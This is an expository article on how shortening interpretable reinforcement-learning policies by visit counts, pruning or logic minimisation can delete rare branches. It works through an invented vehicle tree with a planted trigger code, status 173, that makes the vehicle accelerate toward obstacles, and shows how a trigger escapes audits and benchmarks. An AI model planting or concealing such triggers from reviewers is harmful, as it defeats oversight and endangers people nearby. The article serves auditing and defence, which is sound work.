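# Hidden, rarely used branches in interpretable learned policies

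## What shortening an interpretable policy keeps and what it deletes

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat's policy might be to turn on the heating below 19 degrees. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numerical weights what the program will do next. An interpretable policy is one that a person can read and follow, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, a logic circuit or a short program.

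Interpretable policies are often too long to read, so engineers shorten them. Some methods leave every decision unchanged, while others delete the parts that never ran on recorded inputs. Such deletions can remove behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs, or hide it from the reader, and someone may have planted that behaviour.

Most of the research concerns decision trees. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) gives a standard definition, in which every inner node has a condition and exactly two children, and every leaf (end point) has an output, which for a policy is an action. A decision starts at the root (top node), moves to one of its children depending on whether the condition holds for the current input, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf. A branch is any part of a policy that runs only when a stated condition on the input holds.

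A policy can also be a program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. Their acceleration program receives readings from 29 sensors and uses two of them. The car's position relative to the track axis selects one of two controllers, and the engine speed determines how hard to accelerate. Anyone who reads the program can see that the other 27 sensors have no effect on acceleration on any track, which test driving could not establish.

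### Why people trust readable policies

Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "trust" in a model can mean several things. If it means only confidence that the model scores well, a good score is enough and nobody needs to read the model. But someone who hands over control to a model also cares about which inputs it gets right and what happens when it is used in conditions that differ from training.

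In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a small tree to steer an agent across a grid, past some lava, to a goal square. The tree solved the task consistently. When they read it, they saw that it had essentially learned to keep the square on the agent's left empty, which amounts to following a wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. They then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Neural network policies failed in the same way, but discovering the problem in those policies would have required someone to think of the right test first.

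Some evidence suggests that people can follow decision trees. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) found that people worked out the outputs of decision trees correctly more often than those of logistic regression models or neural networks. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for the game Pong, and the tree programs scored highest on trust. The questionnaire described trust as being able to check that the policy picks the correct action for the correct reasons. However, the study had few participants, all of them experts, and the program they judged was small.

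### Why readable policies grow too long

Engineers usually build a tree policy by training a neural network, running it to collect pairs of inputs and actions, and fitting a tree that imitates those pairs. This process, called distillation, tends to produce large trees. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports a tree with 769 nodes that played Pong perfectly, while an older method needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The paper's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes.

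Trees also grow when the task does not require it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed their distilled trees up to 1,024 leaves. They note that a much smaller tree would have been enough for balancing a pole on a moving cart, but the fitting procedure used the leaves it was allowed. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score on a version of that task using a tree with one test and two leaves.

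Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He suggested that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distinguish how hard it is to reproduce a single decision from how hard it is to read the whole policy. For trees, the two differ widely. A perfectly balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests per decision, but reading all of it means reading 1,024 paths. A hidden branch sits on a path that nobody has had a reason to follow, so being able to trace individual decisions is little help in finding it.

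### A warehouse vehicle with six leaves

A small invented example makes the differences between shortening methods easy to see. A warehouse vehicle has three inputs: the distance d to the nearest obstacle (0 to 50 m), its speed v (0 to 10 m/s) and a status code c (a whole number from 0 to 255). Those ranges make up its declared input domain, the full set of inputs that the policy is stated to accept. Written as a program, its tree looks like this:

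```
if c == 173:      accelerate    # planted
elif c == 201:    brake         # sensor fault
elif d < 5:
    if d > 10:    accelerate    # unreachable
    else:         brake
else:
    if v < 8:     accelerate
    else:         coast
```

The last four leaves describe ordinary driving, except for one that requires d to be both below 5 and above 10, which is impossible. Programs that fit trees often leave contradictory leaves like this.

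Someone inserted the first line on purpose. It is a planted branch, and code 173 is its trigger, the input or input feature that activates it. When the code arrives, the vehicle accelerates even if there is a person one metre ahead. (The comments are there for explanation. Whoever planted the line would have left them out.)

Like the first line, the second tests for one code out of 256 and overrides whatever the distance and speed readings would otherwise decide. The tree's structure doesn't show which line is an attack and which is a safety feature, so a reader has to know what the codes mean. Benign edits can take this form too. In the diving game Seaquest, Kohler and colleagues added one condition at the top of a learned program, telling the agent to surface once it had picked up a diver. The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

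### Static simplification

Static simplification shortens a policy π using only its text and its declared input domain X. The shortened policy π′ gives the same output as π for every input in X.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes two ways to detect a redundant path. The first compares a threshold with the input's declared range. If an input always lies between 0 and 1, the condition "at most −0.1" is always false. The second compares a condition with those above it. If a path already requires an input to be at most 0.5, a later condition that it be at most 0.6 is always true. Ringer and Tokic use another rule that also preserves every output. When both children of a test are leaves with the same action, they replace the test with a single leaf holding that action.

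In the vehicle's tree, the simplifier reaches the test "d > 10" only when d is below 5. The test always fails there, so the simplifier replaces it with the "brake" leaf on the no side. It keeps the tests for codes 173 and 201 because both codes lie within the declared range. No two sibling leaves share an action, so it merges none and stops at five leaves, with the planted branch still readable on the first line.

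Real trees often contain far more redundancy than one leaf in six. Marton and colleagues trained trees with room for 255 nodes, and an average of 50.5 remained after they removed redundant paths. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) goes further and computes a minimal logical form for an entire tree. The underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but the computation is manageable for trees with few leaves.

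The individual rules that a tree implies can also be shortened. In *Relevance-Aware Rule*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) delete conditions from single paths, and one of their two methods guarantees exactly the same predictions as the original tree. For the vehicle, the full rule for ordinary acceleration is "c is not 173, c is not 201, d is at least 5, v is below 8". By their reasoning, the first condition is unnecessary because the vehicle accelerates on code 173 anyway. The shortened rule is still exact, but it no longer contains the trigger. The trigger remains in the complete set of rules because the planted branch keeps its own rule, but an auditor who asks to see only the rule behind one logged decision could miss it.

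The guarantee has two weak points: the declared domain and relations between inputs. If the documentation listed status codes from 0 to 127, a static simplifier would correctly conclude from it that codes 173 and 201 never occur and delete both branches, but the vehicle might still receive those codes. Hong and colleagues similarly note that checks over a finite list of inputs establish nothing about combinations missing from the list. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* left grid-world tasks out of its tree-size averages because the two simple tests do not cover relations between inputs, such as a wall in front of the agent ruling out any other object in the same square.

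The other weak point is error. The 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues illustrates the merging of redundant branches with a fragment of a Pong program that moves the paddle up in one situation and does nothing in two others. The merged version, as printed, moves the paddle up in every case. This is surely a typo, with "UP" in place of "NOOP" (do nothing), but a reader who trusted the shorter text would misunderstand the policy.

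### Structural cuts

A structural cut shortens a policy by limiting its depth or size, and it can change the policy's outputs. In Ringer and Tokic's version, every node below the permitted depth becomes a leaf with the most common action among the data samples that reach it.

Suppose an engineer limits the vehicle's tree to three tests per path. This keeps the tests on code 173, code 201 and "d < 5" but removes the speed test. If most of the recorded driving at 5 m or more was below 8 m/s, the leaf that replaces the speed test will be "accelerate", and the vehicle will no longer coast at high speed. The planted branch survives because it is at the top of the tree. If its author had put the status-code tests at the bottom, a tight enough limit would have removed them and kept the speed test. A structural cut removes branches according to their position, which has no fixed connection to how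 often they run or how much damage they can do.

### Coverage-based simplification

Coverage-based simplification removes or merges parts of a policy that were unused, or made no difference, on observed inputs. Its guarantee is weaker than that of static simplification, because it ensures only that π′(x) = π(x) for every x in the log L, which is usually a tiny part of X.

Say the warehouse has a log of 10,000 decisions from normal operation, covering near and far obstacles and low and high speeds, all with c = 0. A coverage-based simplifier runs each logged input through the tree and counts how many reach each leaf. The leaves for code 173, code 201 and the contradictory distances all have a count of zero. It deletes them, along with the tests that led to them, and three leaves remain:

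```
if d < 5:         brake
elif v < 8:       accelerate
else:             coast
```

This is a very readable policy, and it agrees with the original on all 10,000 logged decisions.

| Leaf of the original tree | Static simplification | Cut to three tests | Coverage-based simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 173: accelerate (planted) | kept | kept | deleted |
| c = 201: brake (sensor fault) | kept | kept | deleted |
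| d < 5 and d > 10: accelerate (unreachable) | deleted | deleted | deleted |
| d < 5: brake | kept | kept | kept |
| d ≥ 5, v < 8: accelerate | kept | kept, now at any speed | kept |
| d ≥ 5, v ≥ 8: coast | kept | deleted | kept |
| Leaves remaining | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Perfect agreement on the log is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many different trees can produce the same log. The search algorithm in *In Search of Trees* (2024) uses this fact to skip trees. For example, after trying a tree with a threshold of 1, it skips the same tree with a threshold of 2 if no state in the resulting trace would have led to a different decision. This is sensible when the aim is to find a tree that performs well from a given start, but an auditor cannot tell from the trace which of the two trees produced it.

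Codes 173 and 201 are off-distribution inputs here, meaning that the recorded data contain such inputs very rarely or not at all. The declared domain still allows them. Verma and colleagues ran into a related gap while searching for their driving programs. A candidate program might steer the car into a wall, which the neural network it was imitating never did, so recordings of the network lacked the very situations in which the program needed correcting. They therefore kept adding new recordings, made while the current program was driving.

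A longer log helps with faults, but it can still miss fairly frequent ones. If the vehicle makes ten decisions a second, 10,000 decisions cover less than 17 minutes. If code 201 occurs independently with probability p at each decision, the chance that the log contains no case of it is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is still about 5% when p is 0.0003, which means a fault every five or six minutes on average. Real faults cluster, so the log is even weaker evidence. The calculation doesn't apply to the planted branch, because whoever holds the trigger decides when to send it and can wait until the logging is over.

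Even sampling inputs evenly from the whole declared domain shows only about 0.46% disagreement between the short tree and the original, so an audit report could truthfully state 99.5% agreement. The two differ for 28% of distance and speed combinations on code 173, for 90% on code 201, and never on the other 254 codes.

An agreement score also gives every input the same weight. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) measured the share of visited states on which simplified policies chose the same action as the original network. On one version of a lunar-landing game, a tree matched the network on 78.0% of states and a logistic regression model on 73.0%, yet the tree earned 45.6% of the network's reward and the regression model 198.4%. The paper therefore treats agreement as a secondary diagnostic.

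### Rare, unobserved and unreachable branches

Coverage-based simplification can delete rare, unobserved, and unreachable branches, though people often call them all "dead" or "unused". A rare branch runs on a small share of inputs. An unobserved branch did not run on any input in a particular log, but might run in a different one. An unreachable branch cannot run on any input in the declared domain, because its conditions contradict each other. Only unreachability follows from the policy and its domain alone, and only unreachable branches are safe to delete without checking what they do.

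The vehicle's planted branch, fault response and contradictory leaf all have a visit count of zero, so the count cannot distinguish them. Looking for dangerous text doesn't distinguish them either, because "Accelerate when d is below 5" looks like a serious defect until the reader notices the second condition.

Rare branches can also be the most important. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in their simulations. They then encoded the tree and the game's physics as a logical formula and passed it to an SMT solver, a program that proves a statement for all inputs or returns a counterexample. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. They repaired the tree by adding a node at the top that takes a safer action in that region, and the solver then proved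 that the controller never loses. Because the tree had already played perfectly in simulation without that node, a simplifier working from recordings of similar games could well find that the node made no difference and remove it. Ringer and Tokic, who prune trees by visit count, likewise warn that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for keeping the reward high.

### Deploying the short tree or showing it

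How much harm the three-leaf tree does depends on how people use it. If they install it in the vehicle in place of the original, code 173 has no special effect, so the attacker loses the trigger even though nobody else knew it existed. The vehicle also loses its response to code 201, which signals a faulty sensor. With that code present, a distance reading of 30 m and a speed of 6 m/s, the original policy brakes, but the three-leaf tree accelerates, relying on a reading that may come from the faulty sensor. An auditor who reads the three leaves is at least reading the policy that runs, and can ask what happens when a sensor fails.

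Alternatively, the six-leaf tree stays in the vehicle and the auditor receives the three-leaf tree as an explanation of it. The fault response and the trigger both still work. The auditor reads a policy that always brakes within 5 m of an obstacle, checks it against 10,000 real decisions, finds no discrepancy and approves it. Nobody needs to lie for this to happen. The person who plants the branch only has to choose a code that normal operation does not produce, and an honest engineer using a standard simplifier then removes the branch from the explanation.

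Papers commonly show readers a shorter tree than the one they test. Qian and colleagues print their trees cut to depth three "for readability", which leaves at most eight leaves, but report agreement and reward figures from the full trees. They disclose this, and there is no reason to suspect anything sinister in the missing parts. However, they also ran a 50-person study of comprehension and trust, with questions based on the printed tree for the game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants worked out which action the tree would choose in four cases and then rated their trust in it. Their ratings therefore apply to the shortened tree, not to the full tree that produced the reported scores.

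Marton and colleagues raise a similar worry about distillation, the step before shortening. When a tree only approximates the trained policy, its readers cannot be sure they are interpreting that policy. They avoid the problem by training the tree directly, so people read the same policy that runs. For a shortened tree offered as an explanation, an exact comparison with the original over the whole declared domain would give equivalent assurance. For the warehouse vehicle, that comparison would immediately reveal code 173.

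## Pruning control policies by how often each node is visited

The coverage-based simplifier in the vehicle example deleted every unvisited leaf at once, without testing how the shorter tree drove. Ringer and Tokic instead shorten trees of up to 1,024 leaves in many small steps, running the policy again after each step to measure its reward. Their usage-based method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), removes the least visited nodes first and reverses any deletion that lowers the reward too much. This protects branches that matter often, but it can still remove a branch that matters only once in a thousand runs.

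### From a neural network to a tree

Ringer and Tokic took trained neural networks from a public library and converted each one into a tree with the 2024 method of Kohler and colleagues. The first round is ordinary distillation, in which the network, called the teacher, controls the system and a program fits a tree to its decisions. From the second round on, the latest tree controls the system, the teacher only supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the program fits a new tree to all the data so far. Kohler and colleagues ran ten rounds of 10,000 steps each and kept the best-scoring tree. Because the tree controls the system in later rounds, the data include states that the teacher never visits, as in Verma and colleagues' search for driving programs.

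The finished tree reflects the teacher only in states that came up during these runs. If the network had a special response to an input that never occurred, the fitting program had no example of it to copy. Kohler and colleagues also drop inputs that stay constant, which cut the inputs for the game Seaquest from 172 to 54. If a program judges constancy from recordings, it would also drop a status code that always read 0 in them, and the tree could not test for that code. So some simplification based on which states were visited can happen before pruning starts.

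The cap of 1,024 leaves gave all tasks a comparable starting point. The MountainCar tree never grew beyond 340 leaves, even when Ringer and Tokic allowed 2,048. The table shows the average reward per episode (one run of the task from start to finish) for each teacher and its tree.

| Task | Teacher (network) | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-link arm) | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 |
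| CartPole (balance a pole) | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum (hold a pendulum upright) | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 |
| Swimmer (swimming robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 8898 ± 124 | 5023 ± 356 |
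| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | 3917 ± 401 | 1815 ± 1061 |

Most trees earn nearly as much reward as their teachers. The trees for the running robot and the walking robot (Walker2d) earn only 56% and 46% as much, probably because 1,024 leaves are too few, as Ringer and Tokic suggest. The LunarLander tree earns more than its teacher, which they think may have been overfitted. All later pruning results are compared with the distilled tree, so the reward that Walker2d lost in distillation is not counted as a loss from pruning.

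### Three pruning methods and a clean-up

Maximum-depth pruning cuts a tree based on its structure. Ringer and Tokic lower the depth limit step by step, pruning the original tree each time, and compare the resulting trees.

Maximum-impurity pruning replaces a node and everything below it with a leaf if nearly all the recorded samples that reach the node have the same action. It measures how mixed the actions are with the Gini index, 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the share of samples with action k. The index is 0 when all samples have the same action. If 1,000 samples reach a node, 999 with the action "accelerate" and one with "brake", the index is 1 − (0.999² + 0.001²), or about 0.002, so the node would become an "accelerate" leaf under almost any practical threshold. This is coverage-based simplification, because it depends on which inputs someone recorded. With a threshold above zero, it can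 even change decisions on the recorded inputs, as it does for the one braking sample here.

DACP is also coverage-based. It ranks nodes by how often the running policy visits them, regardless of their depth or how mixed their samples are, and adds a check on reward.

After every pruning step, all three methods apply subtree collapsing, which merges sibling leaves that have the same action and doesn't change the tree's output. But if the pruning step removed a braking response, the collapsed tree lacks it too, and fewer traces remain of where it was.

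### How DACP tests a deletion

DACP works as follows:

1. Run the tree on the benchmark and record its average reward, R_Base.
2. Run the tree and count the visits to every node.
3. Select the k least visited nodes. At the start, k is the square root of the tree's size, rounded down to a power of two, which gives 32 for a tree with 1,024 leaves.
4. Delete all k nodes and run the benchmark again. If the average reward is high enough, keep the deletion.
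5. If it is too low, split the batch in half and test each half, continuing until the nodes that cost too much reward stand alone. Put those on a list of failures.
6. Collapse redundant subtrees, count visits again and go back to step 3, skipping the failures.
7. When no candidates remain, clear the list and try the failed nodes again. Stop when no deletion passes.

Testing deletions in batches saves time because running the benchmark is the slowest step, and a successful batch of 32 needs only one run. But gains and losses within a batch can cancel out. Ringer and Tokic found that pruning sometimes raises reward, as on Acrobot, perhaps by removing overfitted branches. If one deletion in a batch gains 8 points and another loses 12, the measured loss is only 4, and both deletions may pass.

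The minimum acceptable reward at step i is

```
R_min,i = min( max( R_(i−1) − Δ, Φ ), Γ )
```

where

- R_(i−1) is the average reward of the tree before this step;
- Δ = |R_Base| × δ is the largest loss the rule normally allows in one step, and δ is a tolerance factor between 0 and 1;
- Φ = R_Base − |R_Base| × (1 − φ) is the lowest reward the rule ever accepts, and φ is a stability factor between 0 and 1 − δ;
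- Γ = R_Base − Δ is a ceiling that stops the requirement from rising when pruning happens to improve the policy.

With a baseline reward of 200, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, Δ is 10, Φ is 160 and Γ is 190. If the current tree scores 185, the next one must score at least min(max(175, 160), 190) = 175. A tree that scores 176 passes, and the requirement for the following step becomes 166. Small losses can therefore add up to 40 points below the baseline before the reward reaches the floor of 160. If an early deletion raises the reward to 215, the requirement is only 190, so the next step may lose 25 points.

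The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead uses the smaller of Φ and R_(i−1) − Δ, with no ceiling. With the same numbers, this rule could replace a tree that earns 165 with one that earns 155, then 145, and so on, so Φ is no longer a floor. Anyone who reuses the method should implement the equation in the main text and check which version produced a given set of results.

Ringer and Tokic log every accepted edit with its measured effect. This log may be more useful to an auditor than the short tree, since only the log shows which branches the program deleted.

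### What the LunarLanderContinuous results support

Ringer and Tokic report that DACP did better than the other two methods in most environments. In nearly all of them, reward declined slowly as the trees shrank, then dropped sharply beyond some point. For CartPole, they show a pruning step from eight leaves to six that maintained performance.

They print selected pruning steps for one task, LunarLanderContinuous. The full tree with 1,024 leaves earned a reward of 236.5 ± 95.5, and a pruned tree with 32 leaves earned 206.4 ± 91.0. Pruning removed 97% of the leaves and reduced the reward by 13%, which looks like a good trade. The ± figures appear to be standard deviations across episodes, and they are large compared with the difference of 30.1 points.

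How much one can conclude depends on the number of episodes. The 2025 benchmark by Kohler and colleagues, which inspired this one, averaged reward over 100 episodes. With 100 independent episodes per tree, the standard error of the difference would be √(95.5² + 91.0²)/√100, or about 13 points, and the 95% interval for the loss would run from about 4 to 56 points. With 20 episodes, it would run from a gain of 28 to a loss of 88. The figures are consistent with a modest loss, but they don't show that the two trees perform equally well.

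The 32-leaf tree is also the best of a noisy group. The trees with 33, 31, 30 and 29 leaves earned 194.1, 168.2, 182.1 and 185.3. Removing one leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered the measured average by 38 points and raised the spread to 157.2. Trees with around 120 leaves did even worse. One averaged 136.8 ± 157.8, which suggests a mixture of good landings and very bad ones. Reward then recovered as the tree got smaller.

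Ringer and Tokic describe their acceptance rule as a non-inferiority test. In medical statistics, such a test requires the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie within the tolerance, but DACP's rule compares two averages without accounting for their uncertainty. With 100 episodes and a standard deviation of 95 points, each average has a standard error of 9.5 points, which is about as large as a tolerance of 10.

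All these results come from the standard tasks under identical conditions. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether pruned trees cope with shifted inputs, such as a broken sensor or an unusual starting position, and they planted no triggers. The rewards and leaf counts they report do not show whether a deleted branch would have mattered outside the benchmark.

### Why average reward misses rare branches

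Suppose a policy earns 200 points per episode and the tolerance is 10. One branch handles an emergency that arises in one episode per 1,000, and without the branch that episode earns nothing. Deleting it therefore lowers the average by 200/1,000 = 0.2 points, a fiftieth of the tolerance. DACP would accept the deletion even if its benchmark measured the average perfectly. The loss would exceed the tolerance only if the branch saved 200 points in more than one episode in 20.

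This problem is worse on a real benchmark. There is a 90% chance that 100 episodes contain no such emergency. If one occurs, the average drops by 2 points, and the tree still passes. With a standard deviation of 95 points, detecting the 0.2-point loss at twice its standard error would take about 1.8 million episodes for each tree.

An engineer could raise the penalty for the emergency in the reward function. With a penalty above 10,000 points, deleting the branch would lower the true average reward by more than the tolerance. The guard would still not detect this in a benchmark without an emergency, because deleting a branch that is never visited cannot change the measured reward.

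Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how hard such failures are to find. They trained simulated humanoids to stand. The typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's entire training, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. When they compared 50 versions of the agent by ordinary testing, 36 never fell, so those 36 could not be ranked. A pruning program that compares trees by average reward has the same difficulty.

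As an alternative, they trained a second model on falls by earlier, weaker versions of the agent, used it to predict which starting positions were dangerous, and tested those first. In the median case, this found a fall in about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. A similar check would protect many branches that DACP's benchmark misses. It assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures, which is reasonable for balance, but it would not help with a planted branch that responds to one arbitrary code.

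Nodes can also be ranked by how much harm a wrong action could do. In one version of the distillation procedure described by Kohler and colleagues, each state is weighted by the gap between its expected reward and the reward after the worst possible action. States where one wrong move is disastrous therefore count for more when the tree is fitted. DACP discards this information and ranks nodes by visits alone. Multiplying visits by potential harm would protect important nodes that are rarely visited, as long as they have at least one visit.

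### A theorem about pruning unvisited states

Mazoure, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of Reinforcement Learning Policies in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a mathematical guarantee for pruning by visits. They divide a policy's inputs into cells to turn the policy into a table of states and actions, then prune the states the policy does not visit. The pruned policy chooses each action in a visited state as often as the original did in recorded runs, and chooses at random in unvisited states.

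Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

```
|η(π) − η(π_pruned)| ≤ (2·r_M / (1 − γ)) · √( (3·|S|·|A| + 4·log(1/δ)) / (2N) )
```

Here η is a policy's expected total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The largest possible reward is r_M, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of recorded runs. (This δ is a probability of error and has nothing to do with DACP's tolerance.)

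The result goes back to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019). A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits it. The expected rewards of two policies can therefore differ by no more than the largest reward times the total difference in their visit frequencies. Over many independent runs, the recorded frequencies come close to the true ones. A state that never appears in those runs probably has a low true frequency, so even random behaviour there reduces the expected reward only slightly.

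The guarantee covers average reward in the environment that produced the recordings. It does not limit how badly the pruned policy can behave in any particular state, and it allows random actions in the states where a fault response might be needed.

The theorem also needs many runs to give a useful bound. Mazoure and colleagues counted visits over 200 runs. With that many runs, 100 states and 3 actions, the bound at 95% confidence is about 3.0 × r_M/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between −r_M and r_M, no two policies can differ by more than 2.0 × r_M/(1 − γ), so the bound adds no information. Bringing it down to 0.1 × r_M/(1 − γ) would take about 183,000 runs.

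Simão and colleagues wanted to improve an existing policy, rather than prune it, using only recorded data and without accidentally making it worse. Their algorithm lets the new policy differ from the old one only where the data contain enough examples, and it copies the old policy for rarely seen combinations of state and action. They had to estimate the old policy from recordings because in some applications, such as medicine, nobody has it in explicit form. An engineer who prunes a tree has the original, and the same caution would mean keeping its rarely visited branches.

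### What zero visits shows

The calculation for the vehicle's sensor fault generalises to other branches. If a branch goes unvisited in n independent decisions, the 95% upper bound on its chance of running at each decision is about 3/n. For the vehicle's 10,000 decisions, that bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 11 activations an hour.

By the same calculation, a log must cover three years of operation without a single visit to a branch to establish with 95% confidence that the branch runs less than once a year on average. For a fleet, the three years can be the combined operating time of many vehicles if they work in similar conditions.

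In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) used visit counts to prune a control tree. The tree controlled a simulated five-link robot arm by pushing a joint one way, pushing it the other way or applying no torque. In 10,000 recorded decisions, it pushed one way 7,736 times and the other way 2,264 times, and never chose "no torque". Three nodes had no visits. Removing the unused parts reduced four tests to one and left a rule that reads two of the ten inputs. The pruned policy completed the task in 99% of runs, but it can no longer apply "no torque" in any state.

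The bound of 3/n applies to one branch at a time. A large tree may have hundreds of unvisited leaves, each very unlikely to run but with a substantial combined probability. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates this combined probability by dividing the number of leaves with exactly one visit by the number of decisions. If 12 leaves have one visit each in a log of 10,000 decisions, the estimated chance that the next decision reaches a leaf absent from the log is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At ten decisions a second, that is about 43 such decisions an hour.

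Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why this works. If one decision is removed from the log and its leaf appears nowhere in the rest, that decision would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. Repeating this check for every decision gives the share of surprises, which is the share of decisions whose leaf has a single visit.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) used the estimate to decide when to stop testing software. A testing tool generated random inputs for an image-processing library and recorded which path each input took through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program, so the estimate also served as an upper limit on the chance that the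 next input would crash it.

An auditor could calculate the same figure for a tree from DACP's visit counts. A high value would mean that the log is too short to justify deletions, although it would not identify which unseen leaves are dangerous. A low value is less informative. In the vehicle example, every leaf in the log ran many times, so the estimate is zero even though two reachable leaves are missing from the log.

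### Correlated steps and chosen triggers

These calculations assume independent decisions, but a controller's decisions depend heavily on one another. Dhebar and colleagues' simulation ran at 240 steps a second, so successive states were nearly identical and 10,000 decisions covered only 42 seconds. The runs they plot last less than 150 steps, which suggests the data came from about 70 runs. If the runs are independent, a branch that was never visited in 70 of them could still be active in about 4% of runs.

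Pananjady and colleagues give an example in which correlation between steps makes the Good–Turing estimate far too low. A system usually stays in its current state, but with a small probability p it jumps to a state chosen at random from a very large number. With a million states, a p of 1% and a log of 10,000 steps, the system visits only about 100 different states, so more than 99.9% remain unseen. But it usually stays in each state for many steps, so few states have exactly one visit, and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is at most 1% on average.

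They repair the estimate by removing each step together with a window of neighbouring steps, then checking whether the rest of the log contains the same state. The window has to be longer than the system's mixing time, which is roughly how long its state continues to depend on where it started. The typical squared error shrinks in proportion to the mixing time divided by the length of the log. As a rough guide, if a vehicle's surroundings take a minute to change, 10,000 decisions at ten a second carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Zero visits to a node would then put an upper bound of about 16% on its visit rate, compared with 0.03% if all the decisions were independent.

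Simão and colleagues make the same point about their theorem, whose bound depends on the number of runs, not the number of steps. A million steps from a few long runs may leave great uncertainty, because each state depends on what came before.

A longer log or better treatment of correlation can make these methods reliable for ordinary rare events. Neither helps with a trigger someone chooses, because all these bounds assume that future inputs come from the same process as the recorded ones. Böhme notes that the statistical claims in *STADS* hold only for inputs the testing tool can generate. Uesato and colleagues likewise look for failures only among starting conditions the agent could have met in training.

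In DACP, a planted branch whose trigger never appears and a fault response that is never visited are both among the first candidates for deletion. Removing either one leaves the benchmark reward unchanged apart from random variation.

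## Logic rules and circuits that are minimised on observed inputs

Pruning by visit count removes the parts of a tree that seldom or never run. Methods that shorten logic rules can go further by assigning inputs that don't appear in the data whatever output makes the rule shortest. The shortened rule still gives an output for every input, but on unseen inputs that output may be unrelated to the original policy.

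### Care sets and don't-cares

A logic rule with n true-or-false inputs has 2^n possible input combinations, and its truth table lists the output for each one. Circuit designers call a combination a don't-care if the function may output either 0 or 1 for it. *SAT-Based Complete Don't-Care Computation for Network Optimization* (2007) sets out the standard definitions, under which any function that matches the specification on all the other combinations is a correct implementation. With k don't-cares there are 2^k correct functions, and a design program can pick the one that needs the smallest circuit.

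This freedom is harmless when a combination can never occur, or when nothing uses the result. In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead define don't-cares from data. They run a sample of inputs through part of a network and record which combinations of 0s and 1s arrive there. These combinations form the care set, and the observed truth table lists them with their outputs. The ON set contains the combinations with output 1, and the OFF set contains those with output 0. Every combination outside the care set is a don't-care.

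A minimiser then searches for the shortest rule of the form "(this and this) or (that and that)" that is true for every input in the ON set and false for every input in the OFF set. The rule's terms may also cover don't-cares, which often makes the terms shorter.

Li and colleagues call the unrecorded combinations "satisfiability don't-cares". Chip designers normally use that name for combinations that the preceding logic cannot produce, which a solver can prove, but a combination's absence from a sample does not prove that it is impossible.

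### How a trigger disappears from a formula

For example, a rule with inputs a, b and t might output "a and b" when t is false and the opposite when t is true, so t is a trigger. The sample contains all four combinations of a and b with t false, and none with t true.

| a | b | t | Original output | In the sample? | Output after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
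| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 |

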